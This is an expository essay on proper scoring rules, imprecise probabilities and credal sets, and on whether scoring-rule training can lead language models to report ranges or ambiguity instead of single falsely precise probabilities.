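# Can training on proper scoring rules make a model report ambiguity instead of false precision?

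## Scoring rules and the different things called ambiguity

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast against what happened. If a forecaster gives a 0.7 probability of rain tomorrow, the formula assigns a penalty based on that number and whether it rains. The rule is proper if reporting the probability she believes minimizes her expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Meteorologists developed the idea around 1950, economists and psychologists adopted it to elicit people's beliefs, and developers of language models now use the same formulas as training objectives.

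The usual scoring rules take one probability as input, but one probability is sometimes not an honest answer. The evidence may fit any chance between 25% and 75%, the question may have two readings, or nothing may ever happen that would settle it. Whether training on proper scores can make a model report such things, when a neat figure would be easier to produce, matters because a reader can't tell from "60%" alone what the number represents. If it is a well-measured frequency, the reader can bet on it. If it is the middle of a wide range, half an hour of research might change it a lot. If it comes from two readings of the question, the reader would do better to say which one she meant. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, notes that numbers can imply precision even though speakers often round them, and that vaguer words may suit topics for which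 no precise probability exists.

### What makes a score proper

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that forecasters could not game. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that forecasters often found it easier to analyse the existing scoring schemes than to analyse the weather. He proposed using the squared gap between forecast and outcome. For a yes/no event with forecast probability q, the Brier score is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. (Brier added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the score.) The other common score, log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both.

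If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7 and reports q, her expected Brier score is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q². This equals (q − 0.7)² + 0.21, which is lowest only at q = 0.7. Her expected log loss, −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), is also lowest there, since its slope, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.7.

| Report | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
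| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.632 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.765 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite |

Some sensible-looking penalties don't behave this way. If the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, a forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports q has an expected penalty of 0.7 − 0.4q. The forecaster minimizes it by reporting q = 1, which claims certainty.

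S(q, p) is the expected penalty for reporting q when outcomes follow p. A score is strictly proper if S(p, p) is smaller than S(q, p) for every q other than p. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the first clear statement of this condition to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy.

The Brier score and log loss belong to a large family, and there is a recipe for all of it. Leonard Savage gave a version in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, made it rigorous. Flip the sign, so that scores count as rewards, and let G(p) be the expected reward of an honest forecaster whose belief is p. Leaving aside some conditions on infinite scores, a score for yes/no events is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex (its graph curves upward like a bowl, with no straight stretch)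 and the rewards are

- G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) if the event happens,
- G(q) − qG′(q) if it does not,

where G′ is the slope of G. Weight the two rewards by p and 1 − p and the sum is G(q) + (p − q)G′(q). That is the height, above the point p, of the straight line that touches the curve at q. A line that touches a bowl from below lies under it everywhere except at the point of contact, so only the report q = p earns the full G(p).

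For the Brier score, G(p) is p² − p. Our forecaster's expected score for honestly reporting 0.7 is G(0.7) = −0.21. The expected score for reporting 0.9 instead is −0.25, which is the value at 0.7 of the line that touches the curve at 0.9 with slope 0.8. These are the table's two figures with the sign reversed. For log loss, G(p) is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Any convex G gives a proper scoring rule, so designers have a lot of freedom to choose how heavily to penalize different errors. But the argument always averages the two rewards using a single p, so it applies only to a forecaster who has one.

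A proper score is not strictly proper if the curve of its expected value under honest reporting has a straight segment. Gneiting and Raftery's example is the zero-one score, which is 1 if the outcome the forecaster thought more likely happens and 0 otherwise. It is proper because misreporting never improves the expected score, but reports of 0.51 and 0.99 receive the same score.

Proper scores reward calibration, meaning that claims made at 70% come true 70% of the time, but they also reward distinguishing one case from another. Brier worked through ten forecasts from a period in which it rained three times. Someone with no skill who said 0.3 every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which distinguished wet occasions from dry ones, scored 0.19. Gneiting and Raftery accordingly describe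 the aim of forecasting as sharpness subject to calibration, where a sharp forecast concentrates its probability on few outcomes.

### Where the scores enter training

In pretraining, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is the log loss on the token that came next. Minimising log loss is equivalent to maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting a statistical model. Waghmare and Ziegel show that the true conditional distribution achieves the best possible expected value of any strictly proper score, including log loss. For a language model, that distribution is how often each token follows the text so far. It therefore reflects how often people write a claim, which is different from how likely the claim is to be true.

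Classifiers that predict whether an answer is right come closer to truth. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) train one with log loss and one with the Brier score, to compare with their own method. In that method, the model itself writes an answer and a confidence q, and reinforcement learning trains it with a calibration reward. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of q. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes several related rewards, including a log-loss reward for a confidence attached to each sentence. Reinforcement learning isn't necessary when the training data contain the right choice from a list of options. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) uses such data to apply a proper score directly to the model's probabilities over the options. The same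 paper predicts that the plain reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong will cause overconfidence, because it trains only accuracy.

### Four situations behind one number

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn holds ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is known to be one third, though nobody can say which marble will come out. Statisticians use "aleatoric" for the uncertainty that remains when the odds are known.

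The chance of drawing blue, by contrast, could be anything from 0 to two thirds, and the person drawing does not know which. This ignorance of the chance is called epistemic uncertainty, and evidence reduces it. In an example from *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), someone hands you a coin. You could learn a lot about its bias from a thousand flips, but the next flip would still be just as random.

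Many people would sooner bet on red than on blue, and also sooner bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities supports both choices for someone who maximises expected winnings, since the first requires red to be likelier than blue and the second requires the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports this as a robust finding, though it also cites experiments in which the pattern was rarer. It also gives a rival explanation by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, that people suspect whoever offers a bet on unknown odds has rigged them. I would not rely much on the psychology, but the urn does at least show that "one third" for red and "one third" for blue (the natural guess by symmetry) summarise quite different evidence.

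A model may also split its probability because the question is ambiguous. If someone asks for the capital of Georgia, a model that gives half its probability to Tbilisi and half to Atlanta may have learned both capitals but have no information about which Georgia the person means. "Name a prime number below ten" has four right answers, and a model can spread its probability evenly over them without being uncertain about which numbers are prime. But if the answer key lists only one, the grader will mark the others wrong and score the spread as if it were uncertainty about the facts. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) describes the same problem in image labelling. A network may put 0.5 on each of two labels because people really would split evenly over the picture, or because it has seen too little data and would settle on one label if it saw more. The output of a conventional network does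 not distinguish the two.

Some questions will never be settled, such as whether the First World War would have broken out if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo. Historians can argue about it with evidence, and some answers are better than others. But there will never be an outcome to score a model's probability against, so a scoring rule can't penalize the model whatever probability it states.

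Real questions mix these situations, and terms differ from paper to paper. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) separates first-order uncertainty, about the possible responses to a prompt, from second-order uncertainty, about the probability model itself. The spread between Tbilisi and Atlanta is first-order, and the unknown share of blue marbles is second-order. Damani and colleagues do not make this distinction, but they note in a footnote that once a model has written its answer, it is either right or wrong, so any remaining uncertainty reflects the model's limited information or computing power.

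### Two coins

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses two coins to illustrate the difference between knowing a chance and not knowing it. The fair coin is known to have a one-half chance of heads. The trick coin is equally likely to be double-headed or double-tailed, and nobody has looked to see which.

The right forecast for the next flip of the fair coin is 0.5. For the trick coin it is half of 1 plus half of 0, which is also 0.5. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.693 for either coin, however it lands. A strictly proper score on one flip therefore makes 0.5 the single best report for both coins. A model trained on single flips, one from each of many such coins, should learn to report 0.5 every time.

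But the difference between the coins matters to a gambler who earns a dollar for each head and can choose a coin before every flip. She should start with the trick coin. If it lands heads, she keeps flipping it and wins every time; if it lands tails, she switches to the fair coin, having lost only one flip. Both coins have a forecast of 0.5, so she can't tell from the forecasts which one to flip first.

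The words "each equally likely" in the description of the trick coin supply a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over what the chance might be. It puts half the weight on a chance of 0 and half on a chance of 1, and averaging over it gave the 0.5. If someone instead hands a forecaster a coin with either two heads or two tails and doesn't say how they picked it, she has no weights to average with. She can still assume equal weights, but then the 0.5 comes from her assumption rather than from anything she was told.

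### Credal sets, ranges and false precision

For cases like this, some philosophers and statisticians represent belief by a set of probability distributions, which Isaac Levi called a credal set, because the evidence doesn't single out any one of them. The range for an event runs from the lowest probability that any distribution in the set assigns it to the highest. Blue in Ellsberg's urn has the range [0, 2/3], and heads on the double-sided coin of unknown origin has [0, 1]. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) give a weather example in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, in which one forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 60% and another, with limited data and a coarse model of the atmosphere, can only place it between 50% and 70%.

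A range contains less information than the credal set it comes from. Blue and yellow both have the range [0, 2/3], but the two ranges don't show that the chances of blue and yellow add up to 2/3 in every distribution in the credal set. The width of a range is also separate from its closeness to 0.5. Evidence can balance at 0.5 because there is a lot of it on each side or because there is hardly any.

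False precision means reporting one exact probability when the evidence supports only a range. Levi thought that on some evidence an exact judgement would be "unwarranted and arbitrary", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes him, and that a person could conclude this while perfectly clear about her own mind. Defenders of exact probabilities reply that people fall short of them only because of limits on computation and introspection, which an ideal reasoner would not have. The two sides therefore disagree about whether false precision is a fault at all, and more computing power would not settle that. Rounding doesn't remove false precision, because if the evidence supports anything from 50% to 70%, "60%" is as falsely precise as "61.3%".

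Overconfidence is a different error, a probability that is too extreme. In a series of 85 forecasts in Brier's paper, it rained about half the time when the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more. They could have corrected this by moving their probabilities towards 0.5. That correction can't help someone who says 0.5 when the evidence supports [0.25, 0.75], because she is already there. If she forecasts many events of this kind, half may well happen, and she will then look perfectly calibrated.

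A report is dominated if some other report scores better whatever the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, and both forecasts are graded by the Brier score, where lower is better. Her total is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. A report of 0.5 for each would total 0.50 in either case, so hers is a mistake even if she knows nothing about the weather. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) reviews how Bruno de Finetti turned this into a test of coherence, in which forecasts pass if no rival forecasts dominate them in Brier score.

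No single probability for a single event scores better than another in every outcome, because raising the forecast of rain always helps if it rains and hurts if it stays dry. An exact belief determines which of two reports has the lower expected penalty, but a credal set may not. Suppose a forecaster can only say that the chance of rain is 50% to 70%, and she must report either 0.5 or 0.7. If the chance is 50%, her expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.29 for reporting 0.7, so 0.5 is the better report. If the chance is 70%, the expected scores are 0.25 and 0.21, so 0.7 is better. She therefore has no single expected penalty to minimise, and the impossibility theorems about scoring ranges arise from this.

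## The case that a calibrated probability is enough

A precise Bayesian would tell the forecaster who puts the chance of rain between 50% and 70% to pick a single number. On this view, an ideally rational person has one exact probability for every event, revises it by the rules of conditional probability when evidence comes in, and chooses the option with the highest expected payoff.

### One bet, one price

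The main reason for wanting an exact probability is that decisions seem to need one. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a bet that wins $50 if it rains and loses $4 if it doesn't. If the chance of rain is 20%, the expected gain is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 4 = $6.80, so the bet is worth taking. Below a 4/54 chance of rain, about 7.4%, it isn't. Anyone who has to accept or decline the bet must in effect put the chance of rain above or below that figure.

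A ticket that pays $1 if the next flip lands heads is worth 50 cents whether the coin is fair or a trick coin that is equally likely to be double-headed or double-tailed. The coins differ in other ways, but those differences don't affect the price of a ticket on a single flip.

Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that giving an exact probability for heads doesn't require claiming to know the coin's bias. Her example is a mystery coin from a factory that can make coins of any bias. Someone can give heads a probability of 0.5 and also believe that she has no idea what the coin's chance of heads is, and that it probably isn't 0.5. Being certain that the chance is 0.5 would be a different state of mind. For Carr, the exact probability measures how far the person will rely on heads in her reasoning and bets. It is a fact about her, as her blood pressure is,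 and involves no claim about the coin.

How firmly she holds the 0.5 shows in how it would move with evidence, which philosophers call resilience. If she starts by treating every bias of the mystery coin as equally likely, the usual rules give these forecasts:

| Coin | First flip | After one head | After three heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mystery | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| Trick | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

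So a precise Bayesian can already express the difference between knowing a chance and not knowing it, and sees no need for a second kind of report. A proper score even enforces the difference, since it penalises anyone who sees the trick coin land heads and still says 0.5 for the next flip. (Asking for the probability that two flips both land heads would also separate the coins.)

A proper score also seems to correct whatever a precise Bayesian would count as false precision. A forecast's expected Brier penalty grows with the square of its error, so claiming 0.9 where 0.5 is right adds 0.16 to the penalty, while writing 0.613 where 0.6 is right adds about 0.0002. Scoring therefore corrects the errors that matter, and the leftover decimals do no harm. Skilled forecasters of world politics give exact percentages, and they get much better Brier scores than chance on questions where the evidence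 might have seemed to support only vague opinions. That record is good evidence that exact numbers carry information, though it is weaker evidence about questions on which nobody has a record.

### Evidence that leaves the balance open

The philosopher James Joyce thinks that some evidence doesn't support any exact probability, however well someone reasons from it. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, illustrate his view with an urn of ten balls. You know that three are red, but you don't know the colours of the other seven, so the chance of drawing red is somewhere between 0.3 and 1. Joyce calls evidence specific when it narrows the probability to a single value. Here it only narrows the probability to a range, and the width of that range roughly measures how unspecific the evidence is.

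A precise Bayesian can assign the unknown probabilities by symmetry, but the result depends on how she describes the urn. If each unseen ball is equally likely to be red or not red, the chance of drawing red is 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65. If each is equally likely to be red, green or white, the chance is 0.3 + 0.7/3, or about 0.53, although she has learned nothing more about the urn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from climate science, where modellers may describe ice in clouds by how long it stays there or by how fast it falls, and one is the inverse of the other. Suppose the time is between 1 and 2 units. The probability that it is below 1.5 is 50% if probability is spread evenly over times, but 67% if it is spread evenly over speeds.

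Exact probabilities can also produce ranges. If two events each have a probability of 0.7 and you know nothing about how they are related, the encyclopedia's formula gives a range of 0.4 to 0.7 for the probability that both happen. Multiplying to get 0.49 assumes the events are independent, which no evidence supports.

Sometimes even a range is too crude. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler imagine finding a coin across the street from a factory that makes two kinds of trick coin, one landing heads a quarter of the time and the other three quarters. The evidence supports a bias of 1/4 or 3/4 but nothing between, and a credal set can contain just those two values. A precise Bayesian would answer that her 0.5 is the probability that the next flip lands heads, not an estimate of the coin's bias.

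Carr also quotes Joyce's argument against that answer. Treating every bias of the mystery coin as equally likely gives a price for a bet on the next flip, but it also gives a probability for everything else the coin might do. The probability of fewer than 17 heads in a hundred tosses becomes exactly 17/101, which is 1/606 higher than the chance of rolling a one on a fair die. Joyce asks whether you know enough to call it a plain mistake to bet $100 on the die rather than the coin. Carr says no, and thinks she can say so while keeping her exact probabilities, because whether the bet is a mistake depends on which probabilities the evidence supports, and she may be unsure about that.

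There is also disagreement about what it means to suspend judgement. Carr thinks that assigning a probability well away from 0 and 1 already counts as suspending judgement. According to the encyclopedia, someone with an exact probability will always accept at least one side of any bet, because if one side has a negative expected value, the other has a positive one. Someone with no opinion might prefer to decline both sides.

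Ellsberg's urn, which holds thirty red marbles among ninety, shows how this affects choices. If each bet pays $1, the expected payoff is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "not red". For blue it is anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and for "not blue" from 1/3 to 1, depending on how many of the other sixty marbles are blue. The worst-case rule picks the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest, so someone who follows it will choose red over blue and "not red" over "not blue". Exact probabilities can't support both preferences together.

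A credal set alone doesn't produce the Ellsberg choices. Steele (2007), in *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences*, argues that sets of probabilities can make these choices permissible, but that something further has to explain why a person would prefer them. In my calculation, the worst-case rule produces that preference. Resilience can't explain it for someone who uses precise probabilities. As the encyclopedia notes, resilience distinguishes a well-tested coin from an untested one without giving any reason to prefer betting on the first, and a rule that weighted payoffs by resilience would depart from ordinary expected payoff as much as ranges do. If the Ellsberg choices are rational, then one number per event isn't enough to guide choice. A precise Bayesian has to say that the choices are a mistake, or that the people making them suspect a rigged bet.

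### Arbitrary numbers and arbitrary endpoints

In Elga's best-known example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next thing will be toothpaste, such as 54%, looks arbitrary. But Carr asks why the range [0.2, 0.8] is any better than [0.2, 0.80001]. If the evidence is too unclear to justify one exact number, it is surely too unclear to justify the two exact endpoints of a range.

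Carr considers three replies. First, a defender of ranges could accept several different ranges as reasonable, but a precise Bayesian can equally accept several different numbers. Second, the defender could use the full range [0, 1] whenever the chances are unknown, but they nearly always are, and people can sensibly think some things likelier than others without knowing any chances. Third, the defender could say that the range has blurred edges, with less weight on the probabilities near them. Carr thinks this is the best reply but that it concedes the argument, because the weights can be used to average the range into a single number. She reads the weights as ordinary probabilities about which belief the evidence supports, so the range adds nothing that a precise Bayesian lacks.

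But someone who couldn't weigh the jellyfish against the toothpaste to reach a probability is unlikely to do better at assigning weights to the candidate probabilities. Carr declines to name the right probability for the toothpaste, because she thinks the evidence leaves the right number uncertain too.

An arbitrary endpoint also does less harm than an arbitrary exact probability. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the next object is toothpaste. At a price of 50.5 cents, moving an exact probability from 0.50 to 0.51 turns a seller into a buyer. Moving the top of a range from 0.80 to 0.81 matters only at prices between 80 and 81 cents, where it turns a seller into someone with no view. This gives ranges a modest advantage, since someone who uses one still needs a way to decide what to do at prices inside it.

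### Acting on a range

Elga thinks there isn't a good one. Let H be some claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow, and suppose your range for H is [10%, 80%]. He tells you in advance about two bets, then offers them to you one right after the other.

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both is foolish. A person with an exact probability never refuses both, because A is attractive below 60% and B above 40%. With your range, the lowest expected payoff is −$5 for A and −$7.50 for B, so you refuse both if you judge each bet on its own by the worst-case rule.

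You could bet as if your probability were the midpoint, 45%. You would then take both bets, but you would also have to value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, and the range would serve no purpose. You could let your choices narrow your range, so that refusing A leaves you with [60%, 80%]. Elga objects that putting on a rain poncho would then make you more confident of rain. Or you could plan to take B if you refuse A. But if you care only about money, he says, the plan gives you no reason to take B, because the sums at stake are the same as if nobody had offered you A.

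Chandler, a philosopher at KU Leuven, replied that Elga had not shown that only exact probabilities satisfy his principle, and that at least one version of the range view satisfies a slightly weaker one. Carr, who agrees with Elga about ranges, also notes that the worst-case rule avoids Elga's objection if you count the bets you already hold. Once you have taken A, adding B replaces a worst case of −$5 with a certain gain of $5, so you will take B. Because you can foresee this, you take A. The foolish refusal comes from evaluating each bet separately.

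A more permissive rule forbids an option only when some other option is better on every distribution in the credal set. This is enough for everyday choices, because no sensible distribution makes it safer to walk down the middle of a road than along the pavement. When different distributions favour different options, the rule permits more than one, and you can choose between them on other grounds, such as a promise you have made. You can also name a best guess if someone insists, without treating it as your belief. But the rule may permit almost anything when the range of probabilities is wide and the stakes depend on where in that range the truth lies.

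Precise Bayesians sometimes answer that your choice reveals a probability, since you do eventually choose. The encyclopedia describes a test for this. Someone who is indifferent between two tickets will take whichever one you improve by a cent, while someone who is undecided may stay undecided even after the improvement. A single number can represent only the indifference.

### Evidence that widens a range

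Carr mentions another drawback of the worst-case rule, which is that it can lead people to turn down free information. This happens because learning something can widen a range of probabilities, an effect called dilation.

Suppose you toss a fair coin and a friend tosses a second coin, whose chance of heads, b, could be anything from 0 to 1. The friend looks at both and tells you only whether they match. The probability of a match is ½b + ½(1 − b) = ½, whatever b is. If they match, the probability that your coin landed heads is ½b divided by ½, which is b. If they differ, it is 1 − b. So your probability that the fair coin landed heads widens from ½ to the range [0, 1] whichever answer you get, and you know this before you ask.

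Now suppose you can buy a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if your coin landed heads. Before your friend speaks, the ticket has an expected profit of 10 cents. Afterwards, its lowest expected profit is a loss of 40 cents, so you refuse it. You would therefore pay up to 10 cents not to hear your friend. This can't happen to someone who maximises expected payoff with exact probabilities, because for them free evidence never has negative expected value.

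Defenders of ranges can reply that the widening is correct. If the second coin lands heads 90% of the time, a match makes it 90% likely that yours landed heads. The friend's answer is evidence about your coin unless b is exactly 0.5, but you don't know whether it favors heads or tails. A precise Bayesian stays at 0.5 because she assumes that the possible values of b average out to 0.5.

The loss on the ticket is harder to explain away. You could decide in advance to buy it whatever your friend says, and that plan has an expected profit of 10 cents for every value of b. But you would have to stick to the plan after hearing the answer, when buying would violate the worst-case rule, and Elga's objection to plans applies again. Dilation also means that a wider range doesn't always indicate less evidence. The encyclopedia gives a simpler reason, which is that two equally reliable witnesses may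 report opposite biases in a coin, leaving you with more evidence but still no narrow range.

### What another flip is worth

Both sides agree that a single probability leaves something out. Suppose tickets on heads and tails cost 50 cents each and pay $1 if they win, and you may watch one flip before betting that the next will land the same way. With the fair coin, watching is worth nothing. With the mystery coin, if every bias is equally likely, the two flips match two thirds of the time, so the expected profit is about 17 cents. With the trick coin, the flips always match, so the profit is 50 cents.

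Two flips of a coin from the factory that makes only biases of 1/4 and 3/4 match with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, which gives an expected profit of 12.5 cents. The profit is the same for both kinds of coin, so someone with the credal set {1/4, 3/4} can calculate it without deciding how likely each kind is. Someone who knew only the range [1/4, 3/4] could conclude only that the expected profit is between 0 and 12.5 cents, because the range also includes a fair coin.

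A precise Bayesian works out the value of watching a flip first from how her forecasts would change after it, and a defender of ranges works it out from the credal set. Neither gets it from the first forecast. Carr accepts that a person's probability for heads doesn't by itself show whether she has a definite view of the coin's chance, since that depends on her other beliefs. If she reports only 0.5, watching a flip first could be worth anything from nothing to 50 cents.

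## The case that no ordinary score can reward an honest range

A forecaster could report a range, such as [0.25, 0.75], and receive a penalty that depends on both ends of the range and on the outcome. In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that no continuous, real-valued score of this kind is strictly proper (Proposition 5). A strictly proper score would make honesty the forecaster's best policy whether she believes a single number or a range. "Real-valued" means that the penalty is a single number, and "continuous" means that a small change to either end of the range changes the penalty only slightly.

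### Two scores that fail

The first example is a natural extension of the Brier score that scores the forecaster on whichever end of her range is further from the truth. Her penalty is the squared gap between 1 and the low end if the event happens, and the square of the high end if it doesn't.

A forecaster who reports [0.25, 0.75] gets a penalty of (1 − 0.25)² = 9/16 if the event happens and 0.75² = 9/16 if it doesn't. If she reports 0.5, her penalty is 1/4 in both cases. Reporting her range honestly therefore adds 5/16 to her penalty whatever happens. Raising the low end reduces the penalty if the event happens, lowering the high end reduces it if the event doesn't, and neither change affects the other case. She can keep improving her score by narrowing the range until the two ends meet.

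The other example uses a separate penalty for each end and adds the two together. Penalties of this kind are:

- for a low end a, (1 − a)² if the event happens and 1 + a² if it doesn't,
- for a high end b, 1 + (1 − b)² if the event happens and b² if it doesn't.

Each penalty on its own leads a forecaster who follows the worst-case rule to report one end of her range honestly. Suppose she knows nothing about the event, so her range is [0, 1]. If she reports a low end of 0, her penalty is 1 whatever happens. If she reports 0.5, it could be 1.25, so she reports 0. By the same reasoning, she reports a high end of 1.

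This no longer holds when the penalties are added. The report [0, 1] now gives her a total penalty of 2 in either outcome, while falsely reporting 0.5 for both ends gives 0.25 + 1.25 = 1.5. The risk in a low end of 0.5 is that the event won't happen, and the risk in a high end of 0.5 is that it will. Only one of these can occur, so a larger penalty on one end is offset by a smaller penalty on the other.

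### Why some number beats every range

We can plot each report as a point on a chart, with the penalty if the event happens on the horizontal axis and the penalty if it doesn't on the vertical axis. Points nearer the bottom left are better. Under the Brier score, the single numbers from 0 to 1 form a curve that bends towards that corner. The table lists some points on the curve and three possible ways to score the range [0.25, 0.75].

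| Report | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| [0.25, 0.75], scored by its worse end | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| [0.25, 0.75], scored by its midpoint | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.25, 0.75], scored by its better end | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

Scoring the range by its better end puts it below the curve, where it beats 0.5 in both outcomes. But someone who knows that a coin is fair will then also report the range, and everyone will end up reporting [0, 1], which is never penalized. Scoring the range by its midpoint puts it on the curve, where it ties with 0.5, so forecasters have no reason to report the one they believe rather than the other. Under a strictly proper score, forecasters with precise beliefs must also do best by reporting them, so the score must put every range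 above the curve, where some number always beats it.

The proof assumes that anyone who believes a single number strictly prefers reporting it to reporting anything else, and that the penalties for single numbers change continuously with the number reported. It also uses the fact that, under a strictly proper score, raising the reported number always lowers the penalty if the event happens. For any range R, let x be its penalty if the event happens and y its penalty if it doesn't.

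1. Someone certain that the event will happen must prefer reporting 1 to reporting R. So if the event happens, the penalty for 1 is below x.
2. Suppose that the penalty for reporting 0 is above x if the event happens. As the reported number rises from 0 to 1, its penalty in that outcome falls continuously from above x to below it. Some number q therefore has a penalty of exactly x.
3. Someone who believes q must prefer q to R. Her expected penalty is qx + (1 − q)z for reporting q, where z is the penalty for q if the event doesn't happen, and qx + (1 − q)y for reporting R. The first is smaller only if z is below y.
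4. So q ties with R if the event happens and beats it if it doesn't. A number very slightly above q beats R in both outcomes, because it does better than q if the event happens and only a little worse if it doesn't.
5. The remaining possibility is that 0 does at least as well as R if the event happens. Someone certain that the event won't happen must prefer 0 to R, so 0 also beats R in that outcome. A number slightly above 0 then beats R in both.

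If the range is scored by its worse end, q is 0.25. Both q and the range get a penalty of 0.5625 if the event happens. If it doesn't, q's penalty is 0.0625 and the range's is still 0.5625. Every number strictly between 0.25 and 0.75 gets a smaller penalty than the range whether or not the event happens.

A number that has a lower penalty than R in both outcomes also has a lower expected penalty under every distribution in the forecaster's credal set. She therefore won't report R, whatever rule she uses to make decisions with imprecise probabilities, as long as that rule never picks a dominated report.

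The proof still holds if R is something other than a range, such as the two-member credal set {1/4, 3/4} or a button marked "I don't know", provided the penalty depends only on the report and the outcome. Suppose we add such a button to the Brier score. If pressing it carries a penalty of 0.3, reporting 0.5 always gives a lower penalty. If the button's penalty is 0.2, pressing it is better for everyone whose honest number has an expected penalty above 0.2, meaning a probability between about 0.28 and 0.72. That includes someone who has tested a coin ten thousand times and knows it is fair. Pressing the button can show that a person expects a poor score, but not whether they don't know the chance or know that it is close to a half.

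### The argument from two routes

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane used a different argument, based on a range having two ends while a penalty is a single number. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler give a more general version of the argument.

Suppose two ranges have penalties of 0.2 and 0.4 if the event happens. You can turn one range into the other by gradually moving its ends. Because there are two ends to move, you can do this by two routes that share no ranges except the first and last. If the penalty is continuous, it passes through 0.3 on both routes, so two different ranges have a penalty of 0.3 if the event happens.

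If the event doesn't happen, one of those two ranges has a lower penalty than the other, or they tie. Either way, one range does at least as well as the other in both outcomes, so the score gives someone who believes the other range no reason to prefer reporting it. The score is therefore not strictly proper.

This argument also works for other ways of representing belief, including some that don't use probabilities. The general version also doesn't assume that people with precise beliefs minimise their expected penalty. But it doesn't show whether the report that does at least as well is a number or another range, and it requires the penalty to be continuous across ranges.

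A designer can't exploit that last requirement by making the penalty fall sharply whenever the two ends differ, as a bonus for admitting ignorance. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that occasional jumps aren't enough, because the penalty would have to jump somewhere in every region of the space of ranges. The chart proof rules out the bonus more directly, since it holds however the penalties for ranges jump. If the bonus is small, the range stays above the curve, where a number beats it. If the bonus is large enough to bring the range down to the curve or below, at least one person with a precise belief loses the incentive to report it honestly.

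### Comparing every number with [0, 1]

Singh and colleagues reach a more drastic conclusion in a few lines, without assuming continuity. Their stricter definition of a proper score requires an honest report to have an expected penalty at least as low as any other report's under every distribution in the forecaster's credal set. A score is strictly proper if the honest report also does strictly better under at least one of those distributions. Their Theorem 4.2 states that a proper score must be constant across all reports, and that no score is strictly proper.

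If a score rewards honest reports, a forecaster whose range is [0, 1] must do at least as well by reporting [0, 1] as by reporting p when the chance is p, because every p is in her range. A forecaster who believes the chance is exactly p must do at least as well by reporting p as by reporting [0, 1]. So for every p, the two reports have the same expected penalty when the chance is p. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gains nothing by reporting 0.5 rather than [0, 1], so the score can't be strictly proper.

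A plot of expected penalty against the true chance shows why the score must be constant. Each fixed report gives a straight line, running from the penalty if the event doesn't happen to the penalty if it does. The line for the report 0.5 meets the line for [0, 1] where the chance is 0.5. The line for 0.5 can't go below the line for [0, 1], because [0, 1] has to do at least as well as 0.5 at every chance. Two straight lines that meet partway along without crossing must be the same line, so 0.5 and [0, 1] have identical penalties in both outcomes. The same reasoning applies to every other number strictly between 0 and 1 and to every range.

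The exceptions are the reports 0 and 1. Their lines meet the line for [0, 1] only at the edge of the plot, so they can touch it there and rise above it elsewhere. A proper score can therefore add a penalty for claiming certainty and being wrong. The published theorem omits this exception, but the omission makes little difference, because such a score still gives 0.01, 0.99 and [0, 1] the same penalties.

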